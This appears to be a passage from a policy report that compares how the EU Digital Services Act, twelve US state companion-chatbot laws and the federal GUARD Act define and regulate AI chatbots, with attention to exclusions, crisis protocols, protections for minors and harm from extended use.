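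The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), and none appears to have followed. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 designated platforms and search engines in total. OpenAI had four months to prepare, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), so the new duties do not yet apply.

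It was unclear whether a chatbot could be a search engine under the DSA, because Article 3(j) requires a search engine to be able to search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, February 2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for users, and that chatbots with web search therefore qualify. By then, OpenAI had reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, a figure that has since risen to 159.1 million.

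The definition may also limit what OpenAI has to assess. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, and they expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions. If the search function is read narrowly, OpenAI would have to assess the effects of answers that draw on the web but could leave out a user's nightly conversations with ChatGPT about being lonely.

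That line would be very hard to draw. A user might describe an argument with a colleague and ask whether it counts as bullying. The chatbot could search the web, cite two articles and then reassure the user for another hour in the same conversation. The articles may make the user more confident in a mistaken belief. A reading that covers the whole conversation seems more sensible, since the DSA requires providers to examine the design of the service and its related systems, but neither the Commission nor a court has yet confirmed it.

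The broader reading would matter for research as well as compliance. The DSA requires independent audits and gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. Researchers could use this access to track how people's use of ChatGPT changes over many months, which short experiments can't show.

Product C, the chatbot inside another service, can come under the same duties without being a search engine. If it is a character in a game on Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, Roblox has to consider it when assessing the platform's risks. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether the social network X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok. The investigation focused largely on sexualised images, but it shows that a designated platform can't leave an embedded chatbot out of its assessment.

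Product A's provider may have no duty under the DSA to assess what happens to its users, even if it has 100 million of them. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information and makes it available to the public at its users' request. A private conversation with a companion isn't available to the public, and a companion that can't search the web isn't a search engine. An app where users publish characters for others to talk to might count as a platform, but it would still need 45 million monthly users in the EU before the duty applied.

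## "Companion chatbot": three tests in US state law

US state law can cover a companion app however few users it has. California and New York, two of the first states to regulate companion chatbots, define them by the relationship they can have with a user, and legislators in other states have borrowed from both definitions. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, provides a third model. California's definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, and New York's depends mainly on what it does. The GUARD Act's definition depended on what the chatbot is designed for, until a committee rewrote the bill in 2026.

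### California: what a chatbot is capable of

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that uses ordinary language, adapts its human-like replies to what people write, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The words "including by" introduce two features, a human-like manner and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

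The most important word is "capable", because it covers a chatbot regardless of how its provider advertises it or what most users want from it. An assistant whose memory is off by default is arguably still capable of sustaining a relationship if the user can turn memory on.

The law doesn't define "social needs". Consolation after a bad day is presumably one, and most modern chatbots can provide it. The words "including by" are also ambiguous, because the two features that follow could be examples of how a chatbot meets social needs or requirements for every companion chatbot. A chatbot with a human-like manner and a memory is covered on either reading, but one that remembers nothing from one day to the next is covered only if the features are examples.

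It is also unclear when a relationship is "sustained". In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a chatbot's repeated dealings with the same customer would count. Before the bill became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gave the example of a hotel's virtual concierge. The concierge mainly helps people book rooms, but its friendly personality and memory of returning guests might be enough to meet a social need.

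### New York: what a chatbot does

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and uses the term "AI companion". Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), this is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by doing the following:

- **Memory:** retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage the user to keep engaging.
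- **Questions:** asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user.
- **Personal dialogue:** keeping up "an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user".

The word "and" joins the three behaviours, so a product must have all three. The law counts platonic relationships as well as romantic ones.

The condition about questions is the hardest to apply. If a user asks for a soup recipe and the assistant provides one, then adds, "Are you eating alone again tonight?", that is clearly an unprompted emotional question. But if the user writes "I had an awful day" and the assistant asks what made it so awful, the answer is less clear. The question is about emotions and goes a little further than a direct reply, but the user raised the subject. The law doesn't specify whether such a question counts as unprompted, and chatbots routinely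 ask questions like it.

Gluck and Fryc call New York's approach behaviour-based, but the law's phrase "designed to simulate" adds a condition about design. A provider could argue that nobody designed its model to ask about users' feelings, and that the model learned to do so in training because people rated such replies highly. A regulator could answer that the company made a design choice if it noticed and measured this behaviour and released the product anyway. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but the law's wording doesn't settle the question.

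New York's definition of AI also uses older wording than California's. It refers to "human-defined objectives" and to predictions, recommendations and decisions, much like the OECD's definition before the 2023 revision. This matters less than it might, because New York's definition of an AI companion separately mentions generative AI.

### The GUARD Act: what a chatbot is designed for

U.S. senators introduced the *GUARD Act* in October 2025, mainly to keep minors away from AI companions. Under its original text, an AI companion gives adaptive, human-like responses and is designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapy-like conversation or other personal or emotional exchanges. Gluck and Fryc describe this type of definition as covering chatbots "designed or marketed" for such relationships. The bill never mentioned marketing, so an advertisement could have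 helped prove what a product was designed for, but would not have been a separate ground for covering it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The committee's version, reported to the full Senate on 11 May, replaces the design test with a test of behaviour. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it yet.

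Under the new definition, a chatbot is an AI companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. The first is by expressing persistent affection or attachment, or engaging in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is by presenting a persistent persona and holding itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

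The part about emotional disclosures depends partly on what users choose to say, so a general assistant could count as an AI companion because people confide in it, even if it never asks them a personal question. This avoids the main gap in New York's definition. But the provider would then have to freeze existing accounts until it had verified each user's age, and bar everyone under 18, including teenagers who use the assistant only for homework. Penalties of up to $250,000 per violation would give providers a strong reason to argue that their assistants don't simulate emotional interaction.

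For adults, the bill's companion-specific duties would cover only user accounts and age checks, which the provider would have to repeat periodically. The original version required every chatbot to remind users that it was an AI system at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. The committee removed the 30-minute reminder.

### The four test products

| Product | California's law | New York's law | GUARD Act as introduced | GUARD Act as rewritten |
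|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, companion app | Yes | Yes, if it asks unprompted emotional questions | Yes | Yes |
| B, general assistant with memory | Probably | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably, if users confide in it |
| C, chatbot inside another service | Depends on what else it can discuss | Usually not | Usually not | Possibly, especially if it plays a character |
| D, agent | Possibly, if it also chats | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

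Product B is the hard case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill that reuses California's definition, concludes that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots" because many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. Product B does all four of these things.

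The committee's conclusion fits the wording of the law, although its analysis doesn't bind a court and came a year after the legislature adopted the definition. California excludes productivity tools only if they are used solely for purposes of that kind, and Product B's user also talks to it about being lonely.

New York's definition would cover Product B only if it asked unprompted emotional questions. Even then, its provider could point to the exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. The same assistant could therefore be a companion chatbot under California law but fall outside New York's definition, even if users in both states had the same conversation with it.

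The original GUARD Act is harder to apply to Product B. The provider didn't set out to build a friend, but it did choose to give the assistant a warm tone and a memory, and "facilitate" is a broad word. Executives' public statements could also matter. The committee notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend", and a company that says this would find it difficult to argue that any friendship was unintended.

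Whether Product C is a companion chatbot depends largely on whether it can leave its original subject. A parcel-tracking bot that refuses to discuss anything else falls outside all of these definitions. A game character that remembers players and talks about their divorces could be a companion chatbot in California. It could also be one under the rewritten GUARD Act, because it presents itself as a fictional character.

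Product D could meet California's definition if it holds friendly conversations while it manages someone's mail. But all of these definitions concern a relationship between a person and a chatbot, and the duties that follow concern conversation. Those duties would not address the main risk, which is that the user has stopped checking what Product D sends.

### The twelve states

Most of the twelve companion chatbot laws passed by 1 September 2026 cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain relationships. But Tobey and colleagues identify five with broader definitions, which apply to any bot that imitates a conversation with a person, whether in writing, sound or video.

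| State | In force | What the definition turns on | A notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Capability to meet social needs | Yearly reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| New York | Yes | Design and three behaviours | Reminders for adults as well as minors |
| Hawaii | Yes | Sustained relationship | No exception for business chatbots |
| Georgia | 2027 | Sustained relationship | Extra steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis |
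| Oregon | 2027 | Design to simulate a relationship | Crisis protocols must draw on clinical best practice |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Sustained relationship | No added duties for minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Ability to sustain a relationship | Chatbots may not claim to be human to any user |
| Colorado | 2027 | Simulated conversation | Limits on posing as a doctor, dietitian or lawyer |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Simulated conversation | Ban on offering minors bots foreseeably capable of listed harms |
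| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Simulated conversation | Added duties for minors |

At least two more laws have followed, both in states already in the table. The California law from September requires an assessment of risks to children. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the New York law bans a dozen kinds of unsafe chatbot behaviour with minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

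Summaries of early versions of bills are unreliable because bills can change a great deal before they become law. In February 2026, Gluck and Fryc listed Hawaii's bill among those with extensive exclusions, but the law Hawaii enacted is the only one of the twelve without an exception for business chatbots or other narrow uses.

Washington's bill also changed: Gluck and Fryc grouped it with the bills that follow New York's model, but Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the final law's definition as similar to California's. The version that passed the House, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. Its core definition is slightly broader than California's because a chatbot doesn't have to meet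 a social need to be covered.

The Senate then amended the bill, and the signed law excludes "general virtual assistants", according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The House version did not include this exclusion. Depending on how a court reads the phrase, it could remove Product B from the law entirely.

The five states with broader language avoid most of the argument about Product B. An assistant simulates conversation whatever its tone and whatever the user wants from it, so it meets the definition unless an exception applies. The definition also covers the kind of practical use that may have made people lonelier in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Maine's law, the earliest broad one, requires disclosure but not a crisis protocol. The five newer laws use similar wording and do require crisis protocols, so more products now have that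 duty, though crisis protocols do not address loneliness.

### What operators have to look for

All twelve laws require operators, the companies that offer the chatbots, to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) prohibits offering an AI companion without one. The protocol must include reasonable efforts to detect when users express either, and a notice that refers them to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline.

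California requires operators to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referral notices they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in despair, that the operator had become better at detecting it, or that the chatbot had more users.

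Several state laws extend the protocol to severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. Hawaii and California require operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's law doesn't specify which methods qualify.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to take extra steps when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon, for example, requires additional intervention if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. These rules come closest to addressing extended-interaction harm, because the operator has to consider what the user said earlier. But they apply only after the user has expressed suicidal thoughts or shown another listed sign of crisis.

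A protocol can also fail if it relies on the chatbot to recognise when someone needs help. Aquilina and colleagues found that some models were much less likely to direct a user to help if the user was deluded. An operator that tested its protocol only with simulated users who were not deluded would miss this failure.

Operators must also look for sexual content shown to minors. California requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a user it knows is a minor, or from telling that user to engage in sexual conduct. Most of the other laws also require operators to block sexually explicit content for minors, and many add rules against manipulating minors emotionally or making them dependent. New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's have no heightened duties of this kind.

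The third is the mistaken belief that the chatbot is human. All twelve laws have disclosure rules to prevent it, but they differ on when disclosure is required. In California, the operator must tell an adult that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Both requirements apply to adults and minors.

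California's three-hour reminder also suggests taking a break, but it goes only to users the operator knows are minors. New York's reminder goes to adults too, but it only has to say that they are not communicating with a human. So neither state requires operators to suggest that adults take a break.

### Chatbots used as therapists

Several states have separate laws on AI in mental health care. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 that regulate the use of AI in licensed mental health services but don't define chatbots. Utah's law from the same year regulates chatbots directly. It requires that users be told they are dealing with AI before they can access the chatbot's features, or when they ask. Tobey and colleagues count five more states with laws on mental-health chatbots: Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont.

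These laws mostly cover products that someone designs or presents as a source of mental health care. They leave a gap when a person uses an assistant as a therapist but nobody has offered it as one. Suppose Product B's user talks to the assistant every night about the same argument with their father, and it asks careful questions about what he said and how the user felt. The provider has never mentioned therapy, and the assistant has never claimed to be a therapist, so a law based on purpose or presentation wouldn't apply.

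Illinois's approach covers any AI system used to provide therapy that requires a licensed professional. It might not cover a chatbot that offers sympathetic conversation, because the provider would probably argue that such conversation doesn't require a licence, whether it comes from a friend or a chatbot.

Bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana come closer, since they depend on how the conversation appears to the user. According to Gluck and Fryc, they cover systems that simulate conversations with a therapist and create a reasonable belief that the user is receiving mental health treatment. That could cover a persona called "Dr. Sam", but probably not Product B, whose user knows it isn't a therapist but may rely on it just as heavily.

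The rewritten GUARD Act would require every chatbot available to consumers to notify users at regular intervals that it doesn't provide psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional for such advice. This would be an improvement because the notice would reach Product B's user. However, a notice can't change the fact that many people talk to a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist or don't want to see one.

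### Why a calm adult gets only a reminder

Suppose Product B counts as a companion chatbot in both California and New York. In the first month, an adult user talks to it for an hour a night. By the third month, they talk to it for two hours a night and have stopped answering their sister's calls. By the fourth, they plan their evenings around these conversations and feel anxious when the service is down. They have never mentioned suicide, and they know they are talking to software.

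In New York, this user sees a notice once a day that the assistant isn't human. In California, they may not see one at all, because no reasonable person would mistake the assistant for a human. The crisis protocol doesn't trigger a referral to help because they have expressed no suicidal thoughts, and the rules on minors don't apply. Neither law requires the operator to act if it sees the user's hours double.

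Most triggers in these laws are things an operator can detect in a single message or account record, such as a suicidal statement or a date of birth. Growing dependence isn't visible in either, and neither law requires the operator to compare use from month to month.

Legislators were also responding to particular cases. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 13 lawsuits by early 2026, most of them brought by parents whose children had attempted suicide, harmed themselves or died. Suicide protocols and protections for minors are a sensible response to those cases, but a focus on children can narrow a law, as in Washington's House version. The bill's opening findings recognise that long, personalised conversations may influence any user's beliefs and feelings, but they mention emotional dependency only for minors. Its rules against praising users excessively, making them feel guilty when they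 try to leave, and encouraging them to isolate themselves from friends also protect only minors.

There is a reasonable case for leaving adults alone. Many adults benefit from these conversations, and some would be insulted if a company told them they were too attached to its product. A duty to detect loneliness would also be intrusive, because operators would have to analyse and keep more sensitive information about users' mental health. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that even the suicide protocols may require operators to analyse and keep such information.

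This is a better argument against intervening in individual conversations than against assessing the risk. An operator could track how often its users return over six months without flagging anyone or reading what they wrote.

An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required independent audits of companion chatbot operators, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. Under the enacted law, operators report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but the report may include only the number of crisis referrals and the operator's protocols on suicidal thoughts. An operator that discovered widespread dependence among its adult users could not include that finding in the report.

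## Exclusions and conditions that narrow the chatbot laws

Even these limited duties don't apply to every chatbot. Eleven of the twelve laws exclude some products that would otherwise meet their definitions. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (2026) lists nine exclusions, and a product that fits any one of them is exempt from the whole law. For products that aren't excluded, many duties apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor.

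### Customer service and other business uses

The exclusion for customer service spares companies a compliance burden. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens On Many Companies* (2025) warned that California's definition could cover shopping assistants that remember people's preferences, bank chatbots that help customers manage stress, and "study buddy" chatbots on learning sites. Users can sue under that law for at least $1,000 per violation.

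California excludes a bot "used only for" customer service and a few other business purposes. The word "only" is important for Product C, the chatbot inside another service. Suppose a shop's chatbot usually answers questions about parcels, but one customer mentions a divorce. The chatbot sympathises and asks about it on the customer's next visit. Whether the exclusion still applies depends on the law's exact wording.

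| Wording | State | Does the exclusion still apply to Product C? |
|---|---|---|
| "used only for" customer service | California | Probably not, since the chatbot now does something else as well |
| "operates solely for the purpose of" customer service | Oregon | Unclear, because the shop's purpose hasn't changed but the conversations have |
| "used by a business solely for" customer service | Nebraska | Arguably yes, because the shop itself still uses it only for that |
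| "Primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by business entities" | Nebraska and Idaho | Yes, if the software company that made it sells it mainly to shops |

The Nebraska and Oregon wording comes from the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). If Product C loses the exclusion in California, it is a companion chatbot only if it can meet a user's social needs. Under a "primarily" test, it would remain excluded however many customers confided in it, so nobody would assess whether it could meet those needs.

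The first draft of Washington's law, the State Legislature's *HB 2225*, excluded systems used solely for customer service. Under the text that both chambers passed, a business chatbot loses the exclusion if it sustains a relationship with the user and its outputs are "likely to elicit emotional responses". The definition already covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship, so the emotional-response condition will decide most cases. Product C would probably lose the exclusion when it asked about the divorce.

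This is better than a "primarily" test because it depends on how the chatbot treats the customer. It is also vague, because a customer service bot can elicit an emotional response just by telling someone that their wedding dress is lost in the post. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* finds that neither Washington nor Oregon clearly distinguishes companion chatbots from customer service bots that remember users.

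Some business exclusions extend well beyond shops. Oregon's exclusion covers software that operates solely for "assisting or supporting patient or resident care services in a facility". A care home could give a lonely resident a chatbot for medication reminders and company every evening, and argue that both support the resident's care.

Idaho excludes services open only to people who have "a commercial agreement, enterprise contract, or similar business arrangement" with the operator. Legislators presumably meant to exclude workplace software, but the wording could also cover Product A, the companion app, because its monthly subscribers have made a commercial agreement with its operator. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would exempt every companion app that requires a subscription.

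### Productivity tools

California, Oregon, Washington and Idaho also exclude chatbots used only for productivity, so a program for summarising contracts doesn't need a suicide protocol. Product B, the general assistant, doesn't qualify for this exclusion if people also use it for companionship.

A tool that people use only for work qualifies for the exclusion, although the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that it may still contribute to loneliness. The tool's users lose little in practice, because none of the duties the exclusion removes would have required an operator to look for this effect.

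### Games, voice devices and narrow topics

The California Legislature excludes a chatbot in a video game only if its replies stay within the game and it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. An innkeeper in a fantasy game can therefore talk about dragons without stopping to tell the player that it is software. A character can meet these conditions and still make a player dependent on it, for example by begging them to stay and defend the village every time they try to log off.

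A game studio can keep the exclusion by making its characters unable to talk about self-harm, but a suicidal player who confides in one of them may then get no referral to a crisis line.

The exclusions for voice devices address the worry that a kitchen speaker that sets timers would have to comply. California and Washington exclude stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant, unless they sustain a relationship or generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. Either feature is enough for a speaker to lose this exclusion, whereas a business chatbot in Washington loses its exclusion only if it has both. Oregon's exclusion for speakers has no such condition, so it applies even if the speaker runs on a modern language model and an isolated person talks to it all day.

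Nebraska and Idaho go further by excluding a voice-activated assistant "for a consumer electronic device", whether or not the device is a stand-alone speaker. A phone is a consumer electronic device, so the exclusion might cover a general assistant that people speak to through their phones.

Washington's law probably still covers Product B, because the voice exclusion applies only to stand-alone voice devices and Product B is an app. Hunton's summary mentions an exclusion for "general virtual assistants", but the text that the Washington State Legislature passed has no exclusion in those words, and the voice exclusion is the closest match.

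Nebraska and Idaho also exclude a chatbot "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic". This is sensible for a chatbot about bus timetables, but neither law defines a narrow topic. Some narrow topics, arguably including weight loss and contacting the dead, are riskier than general conversation. A chatbot that claims to pass on messages from a user's late mother could reinforce a delusion while staying on topic.

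Washington's exclusion for educational tools avoids this problem because it covers only tools that serve specific learning objectives in a school or instructional setting and do not offer open-ended companionship.

### Chatbots inside other services

The most important exclusion in Nebraska and Idaho covers "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program" if that program isn't itself a conversational AI service. If the final condition described the feature instead, which the grammar allows, the exclusion would remove only features that the law never covered. Courts usually avoid readings that make a clause pointless.

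Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, warned that this wording could exempt companies with popular chatbots, such as Meta and Google. Nebraska's and Idaho's final laws both contain the wording, and the warning is partly correct for them. Both laws exclude Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Gemini inside Gmail because each is a feature of another program. The separate apps for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI aren't features of another program and simulate conversation for the general public, so both laws cover them unless another exclusion applies.

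These laws therefore exempt many of the places where people use the most popular chatbots, but they don't exempt those chatbots outright. If Product B's provider also builds the assistant into an email program, the lonely user could have the same conversation there as in the separate app, but only the app would need a crisis protocol.

The exclusion for features within another program also undermines the conditions on Idaho's video-game exclusion. A game character that discusses self-harm fails those conditions, but it is still a feature within another program, and one exclusion is enough to take it outside the law. A court might hold that the specific rule on games overrides the general one, since otherwise the conditions would have almost no effect. Nebraska has no separate rule for games, so the general exclusion applies to game characters there.

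Companies have a fair reason to want some exclusion of this kind. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects human-like exchanges with machines to become ubiquitous. If every travel site, bank and recipe app has a chat box that runs on a language model, a law on conversation with machines could apply to much of the internet. A small firm whose chat box helps people find recipes can't easily maintain a protocol for suicidal users.

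Where a chatbot appears is a poor guide to how people use it. Social apps already have data on who a user's friends are and when the user is awake, and lonely teenagers may find those apps' chatbots before any others.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) has a narrower exclusion, which exempts embedded features except those of social media platforms and those designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. It would exempt the recipe site's chat box but not a companion inside a social app. The committee adopted the amendment on 5 May, and the Senate passed four more amendments to the bill three days later, so the final law may be worded differently.

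### Adults and minors

Eichen and Leong observe that the state laws share a structure, with a few duties toward all users and more toward minors. The difference can be large, as in Nebraska's law. For adults, the operator must disclose that the service is AI if a reasonable person would be misled, and try to refer users to crisis services if they mention suicide or self-harm. It also must not deliberately make the chatbot claim it is designed to provide professional mental health care.

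If an account holder is a minor, the operator must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and statements that "simulate emotional dependence", among other things. It can't give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, but it can still do this with adults. A 17-year-old who has spent four months confiding in Product B loses these protections on their eighteenth birthday, even though they are no less attached to it.

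### What the operator has to know

The extra duties toward minors usually depend on what the operator knows about the user's age. Suppose someone with an account tells Product B, "I've got a maths test tomorrow and Mum says lights out at nine," but never gives an age.

| State | When duties toward minors apply | Does this message trigger them? |
|---|---|---|
| California | The operator "knows" the user is a minor | Probably not |
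| Washington | The operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Probably not for a general assistant |
| Nebraska and Idaho | The operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" | Arguable |
| Oregon | The operator "knows or has reason to believe" it | Probably |
| Colorado | The operator knows, and it must estimate users' ages | Possibly, depending on the estimate |

Under a strict knowledge test, an operator can reduce its duties by not asking users' ages. Colorado's enacted law limits this by requiring operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate every user's age, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The summary leaves open whether an operator "knows" that a user is a minor if its software estimates a 70% chance of it.

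Age checks also raise privacy concerns. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that nobody can verify that a user is a minor without invading their privacy. It argued that even the "reasonable certainty" test in Hawaii's bill could push companies into checking ages or collecting too much data about users' behaviour. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation objected that a duty triggered by what an operator "knows" pushes the operator toward age verification without making clear what steps to take.

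This objection is strongest against rules that would require every adult to upload identification before using a chatbot for any purpose, and weaker against Oregon's test, which can apply to information a user has already volunteered. Even so, an operator that wants to be sure it complies may scan conversations for signs that a user is a minor, such as mentions of homework, and people often discuss their health and marriages in those same conversations.

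### Users without accounts

Nebraska and Idaho also limit their special protections for minors to a "minor account holder", meaning a minor who has or opens an account or profile. A child who uses a chatbot without signing in doesn't qualify, even if they tell the chatbot their age. The operator must still have a crisis protocol that covers the child, but it doesn't have to take the extra measures against sexual content. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, described provisions of this kind to Transformer as a "technical loophole".

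The loophole for chatbots used without an account matters more for harm that can happen in a single conversation than for harm that builds up over many, because without an account a chatbot usually can't retain information about a user between conversations. Colorado closes the loophole by protecting minors whether or not they have an account.

### The number of users

A law can also exempt small services, as the Utah bill would have done. The laws in California, Oregon, Washington, Nebraska and Idaho set no minimum number of users.

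Penalties can still favour large companies. Idaho and Nebraska cap civil penalties at $500,000 per operator, which is reached after 500 violations at $1,000 each. Further violations add nothing to the penalty. Actual damages can raise the total in either state, but the attorney general would have to prove them.

### How the wording came about

Transformer identified six bills that closely resembled Oregon's law, in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. All six limited who could sue and carefully defined when the duties toward children applied. As first introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) defined a conversational service in nearly the same words as the Nebraska and Idaho laws.

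The close similarity suggests a common source but doesn't show who wrote it, since legislators often copy from one another. Transformer reported that Google had supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and that its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with legislators.

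The exclusion for embedded features was already in the Nebraska Legislature's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* when Senator Eliot Bostar introduced it. At the hearing, recorded in the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026), another senator asked whether TechNet, an industry group, had brought Bostar the bill. Bostar replied that it began with his own interest in protecting children, and that he then worked with industry on suitable wording. His answer doesn't establish who wrote the exclusion.

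Google's representative and Tech Nebraska, a trade association, testified in favour of the bill. Tech Nebraska asked the committee not to treat "a simple retail support chatbot" like a socially interactive platform. The committee then added the customer service exclusion, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). The committee also made enforcement by the attorney general optional instead of mandatory. The statement lists no opponents, and the committee approved the bill by eight votes to none.

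In March, Transformer expected the bill to die. Its provisions became law in April as the last part of a bill about farmers' data.

The wording met more resistance in Colorado, where parents whose children had died by suicide after extensive chatbot use told lawmakers that the bill didn't go far enough, News From The States reported. The Senate committee added its limited exclusion for embedded features without objection from its members.

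## Laws that define harmful features and harms

In 2026, California, Connecticut and New York each enacted a law that also specifies what a covered chatbot must not do or which harms its operator must look for. These laws come closer to addressing harm from extended interaction than the earlier companion chatbot laws did, but almost all of their new protections are for minors.

### California's law of September 2026

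California's legislature considered two parallel bills on chatbots and children in 2026, and only Senator Steve Padilla's SB 1119 became law. Padilla had the other bill, AB 2023, moved to the inactive file on 30 August (CalMatters, *AB 2023*, 2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a set of bills that included limits on chatbot sessions. SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT.

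The final text of SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and adds a definition of "covered harm". A covered harm is one of the following, if a child's use of the chatbot causes it:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
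- unlawful discrimination

The psychological category can include harm that builds up over months, even if the child never mentions suicide. If a chatbot causes a 14-year-old to stop sleeping and drop their friends, the harm could well be severe, but a slight rise in loneliness would not be. The words "reasonable child" may also narrow the category. If a chatbot reinforced a delusion in a teenager with early psychosis, the operator could argue that a reasonable child would not have developed one.

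From July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess these harms before releasing a new or substantially modified version. It must summarise its evaluations, describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. An operator that bars children is exempt from the assessment and only has to publish how it checks ages.

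An assessment before release can't show how four months of using the new version will affect a child, but an operator updating an existing chatbot has records of how children used the old one. An earlier draft required the assessment to cover "empirical data from actual use", so the operator would have had to consider those records. The draft also required it to cover known vulnerabilities of children and differences between age groups, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final assessment duty includes none of these requirements.

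### Memory, time limits and flattery

The final law also regulates two features that contribute directly to extended-interaction harm. One is "persistent conversational memory", which means using earlier conversations in later ones. Operators must turn it off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. The law makes exceptions for information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or store preferences.

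The rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. It seems to allow memory by default if the operator has effective controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures. These controls could, for example, stop the chatbot from returning to topics the operator has identified as risky, or limit the number of turns in a conversation. Laws rarely address this weakening of safeguards in long chats, which Salmani and Lewis measured.

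The other feature is unlimited use. By default, a child can spend no more than one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day on all of an operator's companion chatbots. Push notifications are also off by default. Each default stays in place unless a parent with a linked account changes it. The limits affect long sessions more than frequent short ones, since 40 two-minute visits a day total only 80 minutes.

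Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing certain things with children, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks or "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support".

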